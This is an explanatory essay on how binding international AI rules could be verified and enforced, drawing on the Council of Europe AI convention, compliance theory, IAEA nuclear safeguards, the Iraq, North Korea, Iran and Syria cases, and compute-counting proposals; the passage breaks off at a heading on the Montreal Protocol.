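# Enforcing binding international rules on AI, and the mandate that would have to come first

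## What binding rules, enforcement and a negotiating mandate are

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are agreements between states about how they, and the companies they regulate, may build and use AI. Most are voluntary. Governments have signed declarations at summits and adopted principles in international organisations, and some have passed laws at home, but no global treaty binds states on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The one multilateral treaty devoted to AI, a Council of Europe convention from 2024, has not entered into force. In September 2026 about twenty governments asked the other members of the United Nations (UN) to explore creating an institution that could set standards for AI and enable checks on whether states meet them.

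A binding rule is an obligation that a state has accepted under international law, usually by joining a treaty. A government that abandons a non-binding pledge may be embarrassed, but it doesn't break the law. Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether a state keeps the rules it has accepted. Enforcement is broader and includes anything that discourages states from breaking a rule or makes it easier to keep, such as sanctions or technical help. A mandate is the decision that sets up a body to study or negotiate something and specifies its subject, output, rules and deadline. An exploratory mandate lets the body examine options without committing anyone to negotiate a treaty.

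### Who detects, who declares, who responds

No world police force enforces treaties. International courts can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision. Enforcing a treaty therefore depends on who detects a breach, who has the authority to declare it a breach, and who responds and how.

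One cold-war dispute slowly went through all of this. The article *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of the national territory, facing outward. This one stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed northeast across Siberia. The United States found it without an international inspectorate. It took years for anyone to declare it a breach, because no court or agency could rule on it and Moscow maintained that the radar tracked objects in space. In response, Washington stayed in the treaty but made progress on further arms control depend on a solution. Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

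In that case the same state detected the breach, made the accusation and responded. That can work between two superpowers that watch each other constantly, but it is much less clear how it would work in a treaty with 150 parties, most of which could neither detect a violation by a great power nor do much about it. Even between the superpowers, the United States had not reacted when the Soviet Union earlier placed radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and some observers thought this encouraged the decision to build at Krasnoyarsk.

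### From shared evidence to a treaty in force

States usually reach a binding rule through a long series of steps. Governments first need some shared evidence that a problem exists. They exchange information about it, and eventually an international body adopts a mandate to negotiate. States then negotiate a treaty, sign it and ratify it. A state ratifies a treaty by completing its domestic approval and accepting the treaty as law. The treaty enters into force, and can be enforced, only once enough states have ratified it. The steps overlap, and some treaties skip one, but the early ones take time. Formal climate negotiations, for example, began in February 1991, after two years of work by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a scientific body that governments had set up to assess the evidence.

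The first treaty does not have to contain the most important rules. Chayes and Chayes describe a common pattern in which states first sign a general convention and add specific protocols later. In 1979, European and North American states agreed to cooperate on air pollution that crosses borders. Later protocols set limits on sulphur dioxide in 1985 and nitrogen oxides in 1988. But a long process does not guarantee success. The UN conference on the law of the sea lasted more than ten years, and the United States, which had sponsored it, rejected the result.

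The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU) and with a wider membership, has taken AI through most of this sequence, starting with an exploratory mandate in September 2019. The terms of reference, *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), required the committee to "examine the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework by the end of 2021. The work was cheap, with two three-day plenary meetings a year and a meetings budget of about €114,000 a year. The committee's feasibility study set out options that ranged from updating existing treaties on human rights, cybercrime and data protection to writing a new binding one, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework*.

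The negotiating mandate came next, in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), which gave a new committee the task of establishing "an international negotiation process" from January 2022, with a deadline of 15 November 2023. The mandate still left some room on legal form, since the framework "can be composed of" a binding instrument, along with further binding or non-binding ones for particular sectors. The Council of Europe later moved the deadline to 30 April 2024, and its ministers adopted the convention on 17 May. It opened for signature in Vilnius that September, just under five years after the exploratory mandate began. Eleven non-member states took part in the talks, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, but China did not.

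### Why states keep treaties, and why they might not

Chayes and Chayes think states generally keep treaties even though there are no police to make them. They call this an assumption, since nobody can count all the occasions on which a state kept or broke its word. They give three reasons for it. Officials find it easier to follow a rule than to recalculate the national interest every week, a state need not join a treaty that does not suit it, and years of negotiation shape what governments take their interests to be.

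Chayes and Chayes argue that when states fall short of their obligations, they have seldom decided to cheat. Often the wording is unclear. The main trade agreement of the time prohibited import quotas, but lawyers could argue about whether it also prohibited the nominally voluntary limits on sales to the United States that the Nixon administration arranged with Japanese steelmakers. Sometimes the state lacks the means to comply. A government can promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent, but power stations and drivers produce the gas, so keeping the promise takes laws, inspectors, money and technical judgment. A treaty on frontier AI would have the same difficulty wherever companies, rather than ministries, train the models. Some changes also take years, so compliance measured at a single moment looks worse than it is.

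If this diagnosis is right, the remedies are clearer rules, help with compliance, reporting and persuasion. Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy". They also think a treaty does not need perfect compliance, as long as violations stay at a level the parties can accept. American drivers, for example, average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit on interstate highways, and the police mostly leave them alone. Chayes and Chayes expect parties to tolerate fewer violations where security is at stake.

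Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement is rare, but argue that a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties are easy to comply with. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras that rehearse less may pick easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they avoid signing ones they expect everybody to break.

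Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Much cold-war arms control was shallow in this sense. The first strategic arms agreement between Washington and Moscow froze land-based missile launchers at the existing level, and the second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious and had far more violations. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Neither unclear wording nor a lack of capacity explains these violations.

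Trade is the best positive evidence for Downs and colleagues' view that deeper commitments come with stronger enforcement. Under the older trade rules, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member votes to reject it.

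The selection argument shows only that a good compliance record proves little. Downs and colleagues grant that this is a long way from showing that enforcement makes deep treaties work. Some cases also seem to count against them, since the missile and troop reductions at the end of the cold war were deep but had no provisions for punishment. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That is plausible but hard to test.

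The two views seem to fit different kinds of rules. A duty to tell other states about AI accidents requires little beyond what a prudent government would do anyway, so the Chayes and Chayes view probably applies. A cap on the size of the models anyone may train would, if it had any effect, stop states from doing something they badly wanted to do, so the worry about cheating looks justified for that kind of rule.

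### The arithmetic of deterrence and joining

We can state this worry more exactly with a small model. Suppose a member state would gain *g* by secretly breaking a rule. If it cheats, the other members catch and punish it with probability *p*, and the penalty leaves it worse off by *S*. Verification also makes mistakes, so a state that keeps the rules suffers the same penalty with probability *f*. Let *b* be the value of honest membership relative to staying outside, before subtracting any wrongful penalties.

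An honest member can expect *b* − *fS*. A cheating member can expect *b* + *g* − *pS*. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when

(*p* − *f*)*S* ≥ *g*

and joining honestly beats staying outside when

*b* > *fS*.

Cheating raises the risk of punishment only by the difference between *p* and *f*, so if inspectors accused the innocent as often as the guilty, no penalty, however large, would deter anyone.

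Take a gain from cheating of 10, a 25 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent chance of false accusation. The penalty must then be at least 10 / 0.20 = 50, and an honest member pays 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 in expected wrongful penalties. A state that values membership at 2 will stay out even though it never meant to cheat. Better verification changes this a good deal:

| Detection (*p*) | False accusation (*f*) | Smallest penalty that deters | Expected cost to an honest member |
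| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 44.4 | 1.11 |

Raising detection to 45 percent halves both the penalty and the honest member's cost. Halving false accusations instead barely reduces the penalty but cuts the honest member's cost slightly more than raising detection does. At the smallest penalty that works, that cost is *fg*/(*p* − *f*), so for a given *g* it depends only on the ratio of detection to false accusation. It is a quarter of what a cheat would gain when *p* is five times *f*, and an eighth when *p* is nine times *f*.

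Good verification matters even more when the penalty is capped. If the other members can impose no more than 20 on a powerful state, the chance of detection in the first example has to reach 55 percent.

The model omits some things that matter for AI. It treats every breach as a choice, but a government may be unable to control its own companies. In that case, a larger *S* only makes joining less attractive, while training and money might solve the problem. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a breach, but vague wording lowers *p* and raises *f*. It treats the value of membership as fixed, though in reality that value depends on who else joins. A state outside the treaty also faces no penalty under it.

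The model also assumes that the others will punish a violation. Punishing hurts them too, and usually all they can do is withdraw their own cooperation. Downs and colleagues work through a repeated version with tariffs, in which two countries would each charge 100 percent without a treaty, and each values the next round at 95 percent of the present one. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to keep both countries complying. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent, because a country would then gain more by cheating than it would lose from the retaliation.

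No one has a good estimate of *g* for frontier AI. If a state believed that a secret training run would give it a lasting military lead, *g* might exceed any penalty its rivals could impose, and a penalty imposed after the run had finished might come too late. In that case, only detecting the run while it could still be stopped would help much.

### Where AI rules stand

Most international commitments on AI are voluntary. They include the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and, from autumn 2023, the G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI Safety Summit. All 193 UN members promised more cooperation on AI when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). A UN Global Dialogue on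 AI Governance met for the first time in July 2026. Most binding law on AI is national or, in the case of the EU's 2024 AI Act, regional.

The Council of Europe convention is the exception, but it is not yet in force. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. No EU member state has signed separately, so on the current list the three Council of Europe members would have to come from outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

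Signing a treaty carries one duty, which is not to defeat its object and purpose before ratification. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, reports his term "expressive hard law" for this condition, in which governments get credit for supporting a binding treaty before its institutions have started work. The article suggests that the delay comes partly from slow domestic procedures and from caution about a forum that could narrow national choices over time while competitors accept no such limits. The EU could move first because it already had the AI Act and so had the least to change, which is close to what Downs and colleagues would expect.

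The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature sets broad obligations. Parties must adopt or maintain measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce risks. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters intended no new human rights obligations, and existing laws may be enough to meet the requirement to "adopt or maintain" measures.

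The exemptions cover much of what a treaty on frontier AI would regulate. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided they respect international law. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Frontier models still in training are therefore largely exempt, although parties must exchange information, "as appropriate", on risks that arise in research.

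Each party to the convention chooses whether to apply its principles and obligations directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, attributes the second option to pressure from the United States and its non-European allies. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the principles to companies, the EU through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, considers the provisions so broad and "fraught with caveats" that their enforceability is in serious doubt, according to SecurityWeek.

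Each party to the convention must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also set up an independent domestic body to oversee its own compliance, so the state's own institutions are responsible for detecting breaches. The conference can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the convention, but it cannot rule that a party is in breach. Parties handle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. There are no inspections and no penalties for non-compliance, and a party can leave on roughly three months' notice.

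## Nuclear and chemical inspections, and who acts on a violation

Unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention, the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have international inspectors and a formal way to declare a state in breach. This section is mostly about the nuclear system because it has faced more determined violators.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, all but five members have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The five are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. The other members must accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The five voluntarily accept some checks, at sites the Agency picks from a list each country provides.

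### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state under full safeguards starts by declaring all its nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the state must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one, and later supply the layout and the planned flow of material. Inspectors use this information to decide where to measure and check that the finished building matches the drawings.

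The state then keeps accounts of the material, and the operator regularly measures what is actually there. Any gap is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If the operator measures 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

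At large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, the measurement error can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, considers a small plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year. If the fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, the plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year. The accounts at such plants are typically off by 0.5 to 1 percent, or 4 to 8 kg, and the Agency assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a weapon. Some commercial plants handle ten times as much fuel.

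A state could also falsify its records, borrow material from another site while inspectors are visiting, or replace fuel assemblies with dummies. Inspectors therefore put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and leave cameras running between visits. Since the mid-1990s they have also sampled dust from surfaces in enrichment plants, because particles of highly enriched uranium are difficult to contain. The Agency treats a broken seal or a refusal of access as a possible sign of diversion and investigates it.

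Only the Agency's 35-member Board of Governors can officially declare such a suspicion a breach. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the procedure under the Agency's statute, in which inspectors report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board can then find the state non-compliant, call on it to correct the breach, and report the case to the Security Council. The Board votes by majority and no member has a veto, whereas a binding Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes and can be vetoed. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

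### How much material, and how fast

The formal objective of safeguards is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". In 1977, an advisory group of technical experts put numbers on "timely" and "significant". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadlines for detection depend on the conversion time, the time a prepared state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts. The figures below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary, except for the detection goals, which come from the 2001 edition. Those goals apply where the Agency hasn't been able to rule out undeclared activities.

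| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran thinks the quantities are far too high. He cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a technically capable state could build a 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, with 3 kg of plutonium, and that a less capable one would need 6 kg. He also points out that a one-month goal is too slow when conversion can take seven days. He finds seven to ten days realistic because the Los Alamos laboratory seems to have made the last uranium parts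 for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even a month would leave too little time for the Agency to write its report and the Board to act on it, let alone for diplomatic pressure.

The Agency also sets targets for the chance of catching a diversion. For material accounting, the 2001 glossary defines a "high" detection probability as 90 percent and a "low" one as 20 percent, and usually keeps false alarms at 5 percent or less. With these numbers in the model from the previous section, a penalty of about 1.2 times the gain from cheating is enough to deter at 90 percent detection, but it has to be almost seven times the gain at 20 percent. At the lower setting, an honest member would lose an average of a third of that gain to wrongful penalties. This overstates the problem, since a statistical alarm only leads to an investigation. A Board vote comes much later, so wrongful punishment should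 be far rarer than false alarms, though the extra care takes time.

### Iraq and North Korea

Inspectors failed to detect Iraq's violation. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad while the country secretly enriched uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. The Agency checked what Iraq had declared and had little means of looking for anything else.

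Inspectors found Iraq's nuclear programme only after the country had invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war. The Security Council then gave them the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and the Board found the country in non-compliance that July. Enforcement worked as well in this case as it ever has. Inspectors had dismantled the nuclear programme by the late 1990s, but this took a military defeat, broad sanctions and a Security Council in which no permanent member was willing to protect Baghdad. In early 2003, the returning inspectors correctly reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search found that the programme had ended in 1991.

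The Agency changed its methods because of this failure. In 1993 it began looking for ways to check that a declaration was complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States can choose whether to accept it. In 2024, 182 states had full safeguards agreements and 137 of them also had the protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The Agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

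In North Korea, by contrast, detection worked almost at once. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium only once. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board referred the case to the Security Council.

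The Council asked North Korea to reconsider in a resolution that imposed no penalties, and China abstained. The United States then took over the matter. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running a separate enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Council adopted sanctions within a week of the test, more than thirteen years after the first referral. By 2017 North Korea had tested five more devices.

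The violator left the treaty before anyone penalized it. The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it sets no penalty for withdrawing to escape a finding of breach. An AI treaty would have the same loophole unless its drafters closed it.

### Iran, referred twice

Iran went through the same procedure twice, twenty years apart, with very different results. *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026), from the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, describes the first case. The Board found in September 2005 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities, and it voted to report this to the Council in February 2006. In July the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. In December, fifteen months after the Board's finding, it imposed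 its first sanctions, which it extended in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Russia and China voted for the sanctions.

The sanctions did not stop enrichment, but they probably helped bring about the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted closer inspection and limits on enrichment. It is hard to say how much credit the Council deserves. NIAC notes that Iran's isolation went well beyond the UN measures, because the United States also penalised foreign companies and banks that did business with Iran.

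The Iran deal's negotiators knew that a permanent member of the Security Council might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so they reversed the effect of the veto. Under a clause that diplomats called "snapback", any of the major powers in the deal could complain of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

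The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran later exceeded the deal's limits, and in February 2021 it stopped carrying out any of its nuclear commitments under it. The Agency had been asking since 2018 about uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared, and on 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over those traces. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback that August, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. Russia and China said the move was legally invalid and did not recognise it.

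The Board again voted separately on the finding and the referral. It put off the referral three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), although under the statute it "shall" report non-compliance. It voted for referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and for that reason Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considered action by the Council unlikely.

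Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a Council resolution, backed by eleven members, to extend the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the restored sanctions. The experts had never started work, because the two countries had already rejected eight candidates, and the Council's committee on the Iran sanctions had no chair and couldn't meet, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports. Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member. Snapback therefore worked as designed, since nobody could veto the return of the sanctions. But applying sanctions takes committees, experts and willing governments, and a permanent member can still obstruct all of those.

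Inspection has suffered most. Before the attacks, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, containing roughly 265 kg of uranium-235. At 25 kg per significant quantity, that would be enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment, a figure also given in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors do not know how much survived. According to the Agency's report of 13 November 2026, summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026), inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, and the Agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material.

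Iran has told the Agency that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends, arguing that bombing has made safe access impossible. War has continued since February 2026, so the argument has some basis, though it also suits Iran. In late November the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said that lawmakers had registered bills to leave the NPT and could pass them quickly if the leadership decided to, according to the Bulgarian news report *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (Vesti.bg, 2026).

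Both times, the inspectors and the Board did their jobs, though slowly. The outcome depended on whether Russia and China were willing to act. The military strikes damaged the enrichment plants but also ended the routine measurements that had shown how much enriched uranium Iran had.

### Chemical inspections and the case of Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to AI than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because most of the sites its inspectors visit are ordinary private factories. It bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the United States, Russia and China, so no group of members has special rights. About a hundred inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carry out the checks.

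The convention sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Nerve agents such as sarin have almost no legitimate use, and states may keep only tiny amounts for purposes such as protective research. Other chemicals have large markets, and states must declare any factory that handles more than a set amount. Inspectors then make routine visits, about 240 a year before the pandemic, to check that the plant does what the declaration describes. For some chemicals they give 48 hours' notice and stay up to four days, and for others they give five days' notice and stay one day. The company can negotiate over access to protect trade secrets.

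Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared sites. To check for hidden ones, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. On paper this is tougher than anything in nuclear safeguards, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

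Governments probably hold back because accusing another state may force them to reveal what their spies know and invite retaliation. If the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accused will also claim to be innocent. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that nobody invokes the procedure when a great power backs the violator. They suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual patterns in computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. States would still have to agree on the trigger, and any state that expected to set it off would presumably fight over the wording.

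Syria had such a patron in Russia. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. The government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation had removed them by mid-2014, but chemical attacks continued. A joint UN and OPCW team attributed several of them, some to the Syrian government. Its work ended after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017.

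The convention's members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify perpetrators. Its investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. Syria then ignored a deadline to declare its remaining weapons, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote and hold office in the organisation.

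This was the first time the members had punished one of their own, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. But the penalty was very light. A government already under heavy Western sanctions lost its vote in The Hague, and it did not change course. Inspectors got real cooperation only after that government fell in December 2024. The suspension shows that a treaty's members can declare a breach and respond by majority vote, though the response may be too weak to change the violator's behavior.

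### What the wider record and the nuclear toolkit offer for AI

Three cases and one suspension are a weak basis for general conclusions, and most treaties never reach a dispute of this kind. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a broader record, the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They examined who does the inspecting under 99 provisions for checking compliance, drawn from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

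Bilateral treaties almost always have the parties inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. An international organisation does the inspecting in 4.9 percent of bilateral cases, compared with 47.4 percent of multilateral ones. A hundred states can't easily organise inspections of one another, and an accusation from a neutral secretariat is harder to dismiss as political.

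In some treaties, the parties promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of surveillance (ten clauses), or not to hide things from them (seven clauses). The second pattern is that all of these clauses are in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty should include such a promise, because states will probably do some of the monitoring of computing themselves. They also found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that transmit data, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

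These results come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, published as a blog post, and the numbers are small. The percentages match 3 of 61 bilateral provisions and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, 99 in total, so the tenfold contrast probably rests on about twenty provisions. More than half of the multilateral provisions still don't use an international inspectorate. Most importantly, the study counts treaty provisions and doesn't measure how well they worked, so the challenge inspection counts the same as any other provision even though nobody has ever used it. Another analysis from the same database, by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), covers 128 agreements going back to 1817 and finds that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

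The study identifies three obstacles specific to AI. First, the same chips train medical models and cyberweapons, so an inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector mostly checks whether a substance is present. Second, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Third, the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes enough every 6 to 24 months that AI inspectors would have to keep rewriting their rules.

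*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, three of them discussed in detail, and considers whether something similar to each could work for AI. Krawec's criteria are technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between states, the political interest in using the tool and the time it would take. She leaves open whether the world needs an IAEA for AI, a question that belongs to the debate over a negotiating mandate.

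| Nuclear tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility, per Krawec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database of open sources, refreshed twice a day and checked by analysts | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state owes | Developers publish incidents, audits and test results | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

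The ranking follows how much consent each tool needs. Researchers could build the database without asking any government or company. Reporting depends on the companies' goodwill, and the hardware list needs an authority that can compel them. Unfortunately, nuclear safeguards are built on the equivalent of the hardware list. The IAEA uses open sources to corroborate declarations and measurements, but an AI database would have no declarations to corroborate. It could still help spot new data centres or incidents that a company has played down, and Krawec makes no larger claim for it.

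### What inspectors could count

Computer chips are the nearest thing in AI to plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both have civilian and military uses, are expensive, come from a few suppliers and can be counted. It also cites researcher Mauricio Baker's judgement that, with certain preparations, verifying AI rules would be no harder than the verification inspectors achieved in nuclear arms control. But chips emit no radiation, so border guards can't detect a smuggled shipment the way they might detect nuclear material.

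A larger difference is that training a forbidden model does not use up chips. A state that diverts plutonium has to move it, which will eventually leave a gap in the accounts, but a state can train a forbidden model by running different software on chips that stay in their declared places. Suppose a rule covered any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. The run would take about 1.16 million chip-days, so 10,000 chips would need 116 days and 100,000 chips less than twelve. A "significant quantity" for AI would therefore have to combine a number of chips with a length of time. An annual inventory could be perfect even if the state had broken the rule many times, so inspectors would need to see how the chips were being used.

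The threshold would also drift, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little. There is also no agreed way to examine a finished model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce evidence that would convince everyone in the field. A breach might also be impossible to undo. Inspectors in Iraq could find and destroy enrichment equipment, but a trained model is a file, and nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted.

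### When the violator holds a veto

The United States and China have most of the leading AI companies, and each can veto any Security Council measure against itself. The nuclear system avoids this problem by exempting the five permanent members from compulsory safeguards, so it has never had to enforce anything against them. An AI treaty on the same model would send inspectors to countries that train few frontier models and let the United States and China choose what to open to inspection.

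In principle, a snapback clause could bind a permanent member of the Security Council. If the Council had agreed in advance on sanctions that would return automatically, the violator could not veto them, because stopping them would require a new resolution. But Washington and Beijing would have had to vote beforehand for sanctions against themselves, and the Iranian case suggests that either could do much afterwards to keep the sanctions from working.

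The two states could also inspect each other, as the Americans and Soviets did at Votkinsk and in Utah. The Council would have no role. If one side cheated, the other would stop observing the limits too. That threat is serious if both want the limits, but weak if either thinks it is ahead. Other states would have to rely on what the two chose to tell them.

The remaining option is the method used against Syria, in which the members of a treaty find a breach and vote by majority to withhold something. Formally, at least, it doesn't need the Council and can be used against any member. But losing voting rights in a new AI organisation would matter very little to the United States or China compared with what a secret lead in AI might be worth. The members would have to control something that even the largest economies would miss.

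## The ozone treaty: trade bans on outsiders and help for those who fall short

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its members agreed to withhold trade in those chemicals from states that stayed out, and later to pay poorer members to comply. In 1995 they restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals over its objection, even though Russia holds a veto in the Security Council.

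### A weak convention with a deadline attached

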